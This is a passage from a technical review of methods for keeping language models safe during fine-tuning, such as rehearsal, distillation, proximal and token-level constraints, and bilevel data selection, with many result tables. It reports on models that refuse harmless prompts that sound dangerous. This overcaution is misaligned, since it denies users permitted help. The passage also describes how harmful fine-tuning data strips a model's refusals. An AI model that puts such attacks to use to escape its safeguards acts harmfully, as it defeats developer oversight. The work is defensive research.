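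They also didn't mix harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the benefit came from the resemblance. Bianchi and colleagues found that 20,000 ordinary instructions didn't prevent over-refusal, which suggests that resemblance matters. Adding a few hundred harmless look-alikes to a rehearsal set of similar size would add little to the cost of training. But Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 of each with no separate task, so we don't yet know how well a few hundred of each would work during ordinary fine-tuning.

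## Is it better to rehearse examples or to hold the model near its old outputs?

Which is better depends on how well the starting model already behaves. Regularization keeps a model's outputs, internal states or weights near those of the starting model. It can preserve refusals of harmful requests while adding few refusals of harmless ones, but it also preserves the starting model's mistakes. Training on written safe answers can correct those mistakes, though in the main experiment it also made models refuse many more harmless requests.

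### How the training signals differ

One way to hold a model near its old outputs is to penalize the KL divergence between the starting model's next-token probabilities, p₀, and the current model's, p_θ:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c))\big]$$

Here c is a prompt plus the answer so far, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the score of token k is p_θ(k) − p₀(k). A written safety example has the same gradient, except with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token in place of p₀(k).

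Suppose the starting model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.40, and fine-tuning lowers it to 0.20. The divergence penalty pushes that word's score up with strength 0.20 and stops once the probability is back at 0.40. Training on a written refusal that starts with that word pushes the score up with strength 0.80 and continues until the probability is close to 1.

Logit distillation compares raw scores instead of probabilities. With z₀ for the starting model's scores, z_θ for the current model's and |V| for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the loss is

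$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{k} \big(z_{\theta,k}(c) - z_{0,k}(c)\big)^2\Big]$$

In Dark Experience Replay (DER), the developer records the starting model's token scores on a set of safety examples before fine-tuning begins. During fine-tuning, a penalty pulls each score back toward its recorded value, in proportion to how far it has moved. Every token counts equally, so the penalty also restrains thousands of tokens that the model would almost never choose.

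Neither penalty has any effect at the first training step, when the model being trained is still identical to the starting model. This is true even for a harmful request that the starting model answers, so neither penalty trains the model to refuse it.

A developer can also hold the model's internal states in place. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed LDIFS, which penalizes the distance between the two models' hidden states h at several layers l while training on a task example x:

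$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \eta \sum_{l} \big\|h_\theta^l(x) - h_0^l(x)\big\|^2$$

The method was developed for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and was tested on ten image classification tasks. It preserved CLIP's ability to recognize other things better than a penalty on weight changes did. Matching only the last layer was not effective. The experiments didn't involve language models or refusals, so they support the general idea but provide little evidence about safety.

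### The same 500 examples with different signals

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested both training on written answers and distillation, using the same safety examples. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code completion, German news summarization and science questions, in turn. They added the same 500 safety examples from WildJailbreak to each task's 5,000 examples. Of the safety examples, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were helpful answers to harmless requests that looked like attempts to get around safeguards.

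They trained each model with the task loss alone, with the written answers, with logit distillation, and with both the answers and distillation. The table gives averages over three task orders. ASR comes from 240 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Like XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but models refuse its prompts more often.

| Model | Training signal | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
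|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | Task only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | Written answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 | Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3 | Task only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 | Written answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
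| Llama 3 | Distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Mistral started out unsafe. Distillation kept fine-tuning from making it less safe, but the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The written answers eliminated almost all harmful answers but also raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 53 points.

Llama 3 had the opposite fault, rarely giving harmful answers but refusing 72.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Fine-tuning on the tasks alone made it much less cautious with both harmful and harmless prompts, and distillation prevented both changes. Distillation therefore also preserved the over-refusal, which is a defect for a developer who considers the original model too cautious. The written answers reduced ASR slightly further but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 4.8% to 24.9%.

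Combining written answers with distillation toward the model's old outputs worked better for Llama 3 than for Mistral. Compared with written answers alone, the combination cut Llama 3's over-refusal on XSTest by more than half and left ASR almost unchanged. For Mistral, it reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by only six points and raised ASR by six. Written answers lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points when used alone but by only 39.6 points when added to distillation, so the two effects aren't additive.

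The main differences are far larger than the variation between random seeds. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds, the standard deviation of ASR was at most 2.5 points. The combined method also ended with a lower ASR than the starting model in all six possible task orders, for both models. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 79.0% to 91.6% with written answers and to 82.4% with distillation.

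None of this was visible in the task scores. Mistral's final code completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with each of the four training signals.

### Why the written answers had such a strong effect

The 350 harmful requests were easy examples, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only those that the starting model already refused. Earlier experiments suggest that such examples have little effect, but these nearly eliminated harmful answers to other requests. Three features of the training may explain the difference.

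The refusals came from WildJailbreak, not from the model, so their wording could still produce a strong training signal. The researchers also averaged the safety loss and the task loss separately within each batch, so a single safety example could count as much as all the task examples in the batch. In a pooled dataset, it would count only as much as one task example. Finally, the model trained on the safety examples three times for each task, or 4,500 examples in total, six times as many as in Pham and colleagues' run with 250 safety examples.

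The experiment therefore compares distillation with heavy rehearsal. Lighter rehearsal might have caused less over-refusal while still correcting many of Mistral's harmful answers. The researchers didn't vary the number of safety examples or the weights of the two losses, so the trade-off may differ in size under ordinary data mixing.

### Changing the share of harmless examples

Including more harmless requests reduced over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the original 70:30 mixture of harmful and harmless requests with a 50:50 mixture, keeping the total at 500. They tried this only with the combined method on Mistral, in two task orders.

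| Task order | Mixture | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code | 70:30 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 50:50 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science | 70:30 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 50:50 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

Even the balanced mixture left over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard at almost four times its starting level. This may be partly because the harmful requests were plainly worded, while the harmless ones used role-play and similar devices. In the simplified model of content and form, helpful answers cancel the effect of refusals on a style only when the harmful and harmless prompts share that style. Plainly worded harmless requests about sensitive subjects might therefore have helped more, but nobody has tested this with the same 500-example design.

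### Preserving the refusal direction doesn't ensure safety

Earlier research found that refusal often depends on one direction in a model's internal states. If so, a developer might hope to monitor safety by checking whether fine-tuning has changed that direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated it by averaging the hidden states for 112 harmful prompts and subtracting the average for 112 harmless ones:

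$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\text{harmful}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\text{harmless}_i)$$

They then measured the cosine between each fine-tuned model's direction and the starting model's.

| Training signal | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, ASR | Llama 3, cosine | Llama 3, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Written answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
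| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

On Mistral, fine-tuning on the tasks alone produced the least safe model and training with written answers produced the safest, yet both rotated the refusal direction by similar amounts. The cosine measures how much the model's representation of refusal has changed, but not whether the change is good or bad.

The researchers also removed each model's own direction from its hidden states and counted how many refusals disappeared. With r̂ for the direction scaled to length 1, the edited state is

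$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot h)$$

This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama 3 and 71% in the distilled model, but only 6% in the model trained on written answers. That last model must have been refusing through some other mechanism. The experiment used one layer per model and 60 test prompts, so it can't show whether the refusals had moved to another layer or spread over several directions. Either way, a developer still has to test the model's answers.

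### Distillation from a safer starting model

Distillation looks much better in *Unforgotten Safety*, where Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared methods from continual learning, the study of how to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They first trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them refusals and half helpful answers to harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, on SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative) and on Python programming. Methods that needed safety examples used 250 for the first two tasks and 500 for programming, or 5% of the task data.

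Besides DER, they tested several other approaches:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) holds the last layer's hidden states near their old values on the task data.
- A-GEM removes the part of a training step that would increase the average loss on the safety examples.
- Refresh Learning rehearses safety examples but adds a small unlearning step before each update.
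- MagMax merges the weight changes from safety training and task training afterwards.

The table gives ASR after fine-tuning on harmless data, averaged over three lists of harmful requests.

| Method | GSM8K | SST-2 | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
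| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The three methods with access to safety examples did best. Refresh Learning had the lowest ASR, but its accuracy on SST-2 was 87.3%, compared with 95.4% for fine-tuning on task data alone. DER lost at most 2.8 points on any task.

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the task data with harmful examples. DER's ASR was 2.3% on GSM8K, 5.9% on SST-2 and 1.7% on programming, compared with 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2% for ordinary rehearsal. A-GEM did worse, with ASRs from 6.8% to 16.6%. When harmful examples made up 30% of the GSM8K data, DER's ASR was still only 4.8%. With 10% harmful data, cutting the safety examples from 250 to 50 raised DER's ASR only slightly, from 2.3% to 3.5%.

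The good results for DER don't contradict its weak effect on Mistral. Here the starting model had just learned to refuse from thousands of examples, and the rehearsal examples came from the same collection, so staying near its old outputs meant staying safe. DER may also have preserved some overcaution, since the models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless prompts after fine-tuning on the poisoned data. The paper doesn't give the starting model's rate, so it isn't clear how much of this overcaution was new.

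LwF needs no safety examples during fine-tuning, and its over-refusal was 3% or less. But on all three tasks, its reported ASR with 10% harmful data is identical to its ASR with harmless data, which may be a copying error. With 20% harmful data, its ASR on GSM8K jumped to 55.6%, so a developer who can't rule out harmful task data shouldn't rely on it.

### Alternating between safety and task data

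Lisa combines rehearsal with a limit on how far the weights can move. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternated between 100 training steps on safety data and 900 on task data. In each phase, a proximal term penalizes the squared distance from the weights at the end of the previous phase:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2$$

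$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

Without this term, 900 steps of task training can undo what the model learned in the preceding 100 steps of safety training. A larger ρ keeps successive versions of the model closer together.

The team first trained the Llama 2 7B base model on BeaverTails answers labelled safe, then used the same kind of data in Lisa. They fine-tuned the model on SST-2 with 0% to 30% harmful examples mixed in. The table gives averages over five such mixtures.

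| Method | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.28% | 95.32% |
| Alternation only | 46.12% | 95.18% |
| Proximal term only | 32.46% | 87.02% |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.58% | 94.75% |

Alternation alone achieved little, so most of the safety benefit came from the proximal term. Combining that term with safety data produced more harmful answers than using the term alone, though task accuracy recovered. One likely reason is that the reference point changes. The proximal term alone keeps the model near its starting weights, while each phase of Lisa keeps it near the weights from the previous phase, so small changes can add up to a large move away from the start.

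When the task data contained no harmful examples, Lisa did not reduce harmful answers. Their share was 34.9%, compared with 34.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The safety data may have left little room for improvement, because training on it alone still gave about 34%. Alssum and colleagues got much better results from Lisa with refusals from WildJailbreak, but they also used different tests and a different judge. With 10% harmful data, their ASR was between 1.2% and 6.6%. Lisa's over-refusal was higher than DER's on GSM8K and programming, and slightly lower on SST-2.

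### Limiting changes to the first tokens

Refusals depend heavily on their opening words, so a developer can try to protect only those. The penalty that Qi and colleagues used on the first five tokens replaces the ordinary loss on a training answer y with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens, as usual. The effect is easier to see from the gradient, which equals the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by

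$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \big(p_\theta(y_t)/p_0(y_t)\big)^{\beta_t}}$$

The ratio of probabilities and the multiplier both start at 1. As training makes a token more likely, the multiplier shrinks, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is large. With the published settings, if a token has become ten times as likely as it was in the starting model, its gradient falls to 48% of its ordinary strength at the first position, 2% at positions two to five, and 89% after that. The model can therefore still learn the body of an answer but has difficulty learning a new way to begin it.

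The constraint worked well against a small attack. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constraint. For a Gemma model, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%.

The constraint did much worse in a later test with newer models and more harmful data. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. They also tested their own method, PACT, which penalizes divergence on about 50 tokens associated with safety. The table gives ASR on HarmBench.

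| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | No defence | First-token constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SST-2 | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The multiplier never reaches zero, so enough harmful examples can still change the opening tokens, only more slowly. That may explain why the constraint worked against 100 examples but not 500. The constraint also prevented Qwen2.5 from learning the mathematics task. Its accuracy was 55.95%, compared with 81.65% for ordinary fine-tuning.

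PACT chooses which tokens to constrain by comparing an aligned model with its base version on refusals of harmful prompts. Alignment most raised the probability of tokens such as "I", "cannot" and "but". In a test on news classification, the attack success rate was 73.0% with a divergence penalty over the whole vocabulary, and restricting the penalty to the chosen tokens lowered it only to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%.

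The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from changing the starting model's input. During training on a harmful example, the starting model is normally given the request and the harmful answer so far. It may then no longer assign a high probability to refusing, so matching its outputs does very little to preserve refusals. Wang and colleagues blended in the predictions it makes when the request is removed, which gave a safer reference. A divergence penalty therefore needs suitable text as well as a safe starting model. Measuring the divergence on separate harmful requests, before any harmful answer has begun, would avoid the problem more directly.

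### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Most of these methods control an average, which can hide serious failures. Suppose the loss on 90 of 100 safety examples doesn't change, while the loss on the other ten rises by 1. The average rises by only 0.1, but each of those ten safe answers becomes less than half as likely. If the loss on some of the 90 fell instead, the average might not rise at all.

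Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, proposed a chance constraint, which limits the share of safety examples that get worse by more than a set amount. For a harmful prompt hᵢ with safe answer sᵢ, the change in loss is

$$\Delta_i = \log p_0(s_i \mid h_i) - \log p_\theta(s_i \mid h_i)$$

The constraint allows at most a share a of the n examples to exceed a threshold τ:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le a$$

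The term in the sum is 1 for an example over the threshold and 0 otherwise. Training can't follow such a sudden jump, so the method uses a sloping function that is never smaller:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + b(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\big) - a \le 0$$

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1, b is 10 and a is 0.05. With these values, the term inside the maximum simplifies to 10Δᵢ, and the constraint becomes

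$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005$$

In practice, the method still limits an average, but the average counts only the examples that got worse, so improvements elsewhere can't offset them. The limit is strict enough to guarantee that no more than 5% of the examples exceed the threshold. It can also rule out harmless drift, since a rise of 0.01 on every example would break the limit even if no example came near the threshold.

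At each step, the method checks whether the ordinary update would break the constraint too quickly. If not, it leaves the update alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that prevents this:

$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \mu \nabla g, \qquad \mu = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

Here κ controls how quickly the model may approach the limit. A-GEM makes a correction of the same form, but for the average safety loss. The correction trains the model on the written safe answers, with a weight that changes from step to step, but only on examples where the model does worse than it did at the start. The method therefore uses written answers to preserve the starting model's behaviour, not to improve it.

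Entesari and Fazlyab trained three instruction-tuned models on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labelled safe, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The 5,000 safe pairs also served as the safety examples in the constraint. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Original | After BeaverTails | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, constraint | GSM8K, no defence | GSM8K, constraint |
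|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

Even with this much harmful data, the constraint kept the model's harmful-answer rate within about one point of its level after the BeaverTails training in every case. But that training had made two of the three models less safe, and the constraint kept them that way. Llama 3.1 finished with a harmful-answer rate of at least 77.6%, more than 20 points above the original model's.

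The constraint also limited learning on GSM8K. The smaller Qwen model reached 26.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% without a defence, although two other methods with similar levels of harm reached less than 14%. Each training step took about twice as long as usual. The comparison doesn't include ordinary rehearsal, so it doesn't show whether limiting the share of failures works better than adding the same examples to the task data.

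### Choosing a signal for each example

Before choosing a method, a developer should measure the starting model's attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal. If both are acceptable, distillation is the better choice because it adds little over-refusal and leaves task performance almost unchanged. A model that answers many harmful requests needs written refusals instead, and one that refuses too many harmless requests needs written helpful answers, since distilling its scores on those prompts would reinforce the over-refusal.

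The choice doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. A developer could distill the starting model's scores where it behaves well and use written answers where it fails. GR-SAP, which trains on the model's own answers and rewrites the unsafe ones as refusals, already comes close to this. If the starting model writes answers by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected loss on them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(p_0)$$

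The last term is the entropy of the starting model's answers, which fine-tuning can't change. Training on unedited answers is therefore equivalent, on average, to a divergence penalty. Each rewritten refusal replaces that penalty with a correction, which may be why the rewritten refusals mattered so much for Llama 3. Nobody appears to have compared this approach with logit distillation on the same prompts, or measured whether it avoids the over-refusal that written answers caused in Mistral.

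## Does bilevel selection find better data?

Bilevel selection can pick out harmful examples in a user's data, but there is little evidence that it finds better safety examples than simpler methods do. The technique chooses training data by checking how safe a model becomes after training on it. SEAL, the original version for safe fine-tuning, filters the user's data and doesn't choose safety examples. A later method uses bilevel selection to choose a single refusal, but almost any clear refusal would have had most of the same effect.

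### One optimization inside another

In a bilevel problem, the inner part trains a model on weighted data, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the trained model scores well on a separate test.

Suppose a model is a single number, θ, and the user has two examples. The first fits best when θ is 0 and the second when θ is 4. Training minimizes the weighted squared error, with weight w on the first example and 1 − w on the second, which gives θ = 4(1 − w). If the model does best on the safety test when θ = 1, the best weight is w = 0.75, because training on that mixture ends at exactly 1. The outer problem can change θ only by changing the data used for training.

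A language model has no such formula, so each trial set of weights would need its own fine-tuning run. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, found a way around this for user data that may contain harmful examples. Their problem is

$$\min_\omega \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell(\theta^*(\omega); s_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma_j(\omega)\, \ell(\theta; z_j)$$

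The zⱼ are the user's N examples, the sᵢ are M examples from a "safe" dataset, and ℓ is the average loss per token. Each user example has a score ωⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights σⱼ that add up to 1. Once the scores are trained, the developer keeps the highest-scoring share of the user's data and runs ordinary fine-tuning on it. The safe dataset is used only to score the user's examples, not as rehearsal data in the final run.

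### The penalty and the update

Shen and colleagues replace the inner problem with a penalty for failing to solve it:

$$P(\omega, \theta) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_j \sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_j) - \min_{\theta'} \sum_j \sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta'; z_j)\Big)$$

The penalty is zero only when θ fits the weighted user data as well as any model could. Training minimizes (1 − γ) times the safe loss plus γ times the penalty, over θ and ω together. The closer γ is to 1, the more strictly this pushes θ to solve the inner problem. The method needs only ordinary gradients, so it is feasible for large models.

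In practice, it compares two models. One trains on both the safe data and the weighted user data, and the other, θ̂, only on the weighted user data. Let gⱼ be the first model's loss on example j minus the second's. Averaged over the data, with step size α, the scores change by

$$\Delta\omega_j = -\alpha\,\sigma_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k \sigma_k g_k\Big)$$

An example loses weight if its gap is larger than the weighted average, because a large gap suggests that learning the example conflicts with fitting the safe data. A version that needs less compute drops the second model and sets its loss to zero, so gⱼ is just the first model's loss. Shen and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

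The table works through one step for three invented examples, starting from equal weights with α = 3.

| User example | Loss with safe data | Loss without | Gap | New weight, full version | New weight, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy harmless question | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Difficult harmless question | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Harmful answer | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

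In the full version, the average gap is 0.53, so the harmful example's score falls by 0.87 and the other two rise by 0.43. The version that needs less compute also lowers the weight of the difficult harmless question, because it can't distinguish an example that conflicts with the safe data from one that is merely hard to learn.

The settings for Llama 3 simplified the method further. γ started at 0 and rose by 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, so it never exceeded 0.09 and the safe loss always had at least 91% of the weight. A much simpler method, training a model on the safe dataset and discarding the user examples with the highest loss under that model, would probably have produced a similar ranking.

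### A yardstick with few refusals

In the main experiment, the safe dataset was 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction-following dataset with answers from GPT-4. It probably contains few refusals, since it is meant to teach models to follow instructions, but nobody appears to have counted them. The user's data consisted of another 90,000 SlimOrca examples and 22,000 potentially harmful exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming collection.

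The harmless data and the data it was judged against therefore came from the same source, while the harmful data came from a different one. A selector could do well here by recognizing SlimOrca's style, without detecting harm at all. The published examples suggest this happened to some extent. Of the three low-ranked examples shown for Llama 3, one gives advice on training a dog to attack people, but the other two are harmless. One is a reading question whose answer addresses the user as "sweetie", and the other is a one-sentence description of a university association's headquarters.

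### SEAL against rehearsal

Shen and colleagues kept the top 80% of the user's data and compared SEAL with rehearsal, using the amount of safety data that Bianchi and colleagues recommend. They report each model's win rate, which is the percentage of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred its answer to that of a model fine-tuned on all the user's data, so 50 means no difference. HEx-PHI is the list of harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues, HH is a set of Anthropic dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Merlinite is a model derived from Mistral 7B.

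| Method | Llama 3, HEx-PHI | Llama 3, HH | Merlinite, HEx-PHI | Merlinite, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.31 | 50.78 | 49.97 | 60.00 |
| Rehearsal | 64.49 | 57.97 | 62.85 | 64.38 |
| SEAL | 69.29 | 60.22 | 61.50 | 76.72 |
| SEAL and rehearsal | 77.28 | 67.19 | 64.87 | 76.41 |

On HEx-PHI, SEAL beats rehearsal by 4.8 points for Llama 3, while rehearsal is slightly ahead for Merlinite. With about 330 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, so neither difference is convincing. Combining the methods gave the best HEx-PHI result for both models. This makes sense because filtering removes examples that teach the model to comply, and rehearsal adds examples that teach it to refuse.

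### What happens with random selection

A second experiment on Merlinite casts doubt on part of SEAL's benefit. Shen and colleagues varied the share of data they kept and used smaller models, Phi-3 and Pythia, to rank the examples. The table gives the gain in win rate over fine-tuning on all the data, in percentage points. Safety is the average of HEx-PHI and HH, and the task score comes from SlimOrca.

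| Data kept | Safety | Task | Hours to train selector | Hours to fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL with Pythia, 20% | +14.5 | +4.7 | 14 | 3 |
| SEAL with Phi-3, 20% | +14.2 | +3.3 | 20 | 3 |
| Random 20% | +15.2 | +2.9 | 0 | 3 |
| SEAL with Pythia, 80% | +15.7 | +4.8 | 14 | 13 |
| SEAL with Phi-3, 80% | +19.1 | +5.8 | 20 | 13 |
| Random 80% | +5.0 | +5.0 | 0 | 13 |

Keeping a random 20% of the data improved safety as much as keeping the 20% that SEAL ranked highest. A random sample has the same proportion of harmful examples as the full dataset, so its improvement must come from training on less data. A fairer comparison would keep the number of training steps constant.

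When 80% of the data was kept, SEAL did much better than random selection, and less training can't explain the difference. But this setting suits SEAL unusually well. Harmful exchanges made up 19.6% of the data, so removing the worst 20% under a perfect ranking would remove nearly all of them and almost nothing else. A developer who doesn't know how much of a dataset is harmful can't choose the cut-off this well.

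SEAL achieved little when the data were already harmless. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 general instructions, keeping 90% of them and using Alpaca as the reference dataset. On HEx-PHI, SEAL's win rate was 52.58, compared with 53.48 for random selection. They left rehearsal out of this comparison because they had seen no advantage from it, but they give no figures. The data contain no openly harmful examples to find, and removing whole examples can't stop the rest from weakening refusals.

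### Using bilevel selection to choose a refusal

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, applied bilevel selection to the safety examples themselves. Their method repairs a model after fine-tuning instead of protecting it during fine-tuning. The outer problem chooses m examples from a pool of candidates to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_w) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_* \,\|\, p_w)$$

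Here p₀ is the starting model, p\* the fine-tuned model and p_w the model after further training on the chosen examples. The first term rewards returning to the starting model's behaviour on harmful prompts, and the second rewards keeping what the model learned from the task. The full objective also penalizes the size of the selection, but that term is constant once m is fixed.

The pool held 256 harmful requests with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. With m set to 1, the method chose a question about bypassing system security checks and its two-sentence refusal. The researchers trained damaged models on this one example for ten epochs. The table gives the ASR for models first fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

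| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair hardly affected what the models had learned. When Llama was fine-tuned on GSM8K with 100 harmful examples added, its mathematics accuracy was 84.7% both before and after the repair, while its ASR fell from 93.6% to 0%. The repair worked even when the user's data included the same security question with a harmful answer.

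However, the bilevel search probably contributed little. Zhang, He and colleagues also repaired a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an ASR of 95.2%, with 14 different refusals, one at a time. The three refusals of general requests reduced the ASR to 0.3% or less, and the least effective of the 14, about malware, still reduced it to 16.4%. Choosing well therefore accounts for at most 16 points of a 95-point improvement, and a developer could choose by trying each candidate.

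The example doesn't have to be a standard refusal. The search picked one from a sample of Anthropic's dialogues in which the user asks the assistant to "tell me something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. This example brought ASR to 0% for both Llama models. The search also found a refusal in BeaverTails that worked equally well, although rehearsing random samples from that dataset makes models less safe.

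### Why one example can be enough for a repair

During rehearsal, the task data push the model away from refusing. One safety example among 20,000 task examples has a weight λ of only 0.00005, so in the simplified balance described earlier, even a slight push from the task data outweighs it. A repair uses no task data, so nothing opposes the refusal, and any amount of training on the refusal moves its probability towards 1.

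The training signal is also strong from the first step, because a damaged model gives the refusal a low probability. The models in these experiments had learned to refuse before they were damaged, unlike the base models in the main experiments by Pham and colleagues.

Shared refusal openings may explain why the effect spreads from one request to others. Zhang, He and colleagues compared the gradient from their chosen example with the average gradient from the whole pool. The main directions of the two gradients overlapped by 0.85 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Different refusals therefore change the weights in similar ways.

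They also found that each safety gradient is nearly low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of it. The 20 largest components held 86% to 95% of its energy, measured as the sum of squared singular values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any short example would give a low-rank gradient, whether or not it concerned safety. For any weight matrix, the gradient from one example is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens.

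The paper's convergence theorem shows that the number of training steps can depend on this effective rank instead of the number of weights in the model. But the theorem has a similar limit, because it concerns the loss on the repair example and doesn't show that the model will refuse other harmful requests.

The main unanswered question is whether the model learns to refuse too much, which could easily happen after ten passes over a single refusal example with no harmless examples beside it. The researchers measured task performance and general ability but didn't test the model on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When they added the safety gradient directly to the weights, a correction more than 1.2 times the standard strength made the model refuse harmless requests.

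### Weighting the user's data and rehearsing as well

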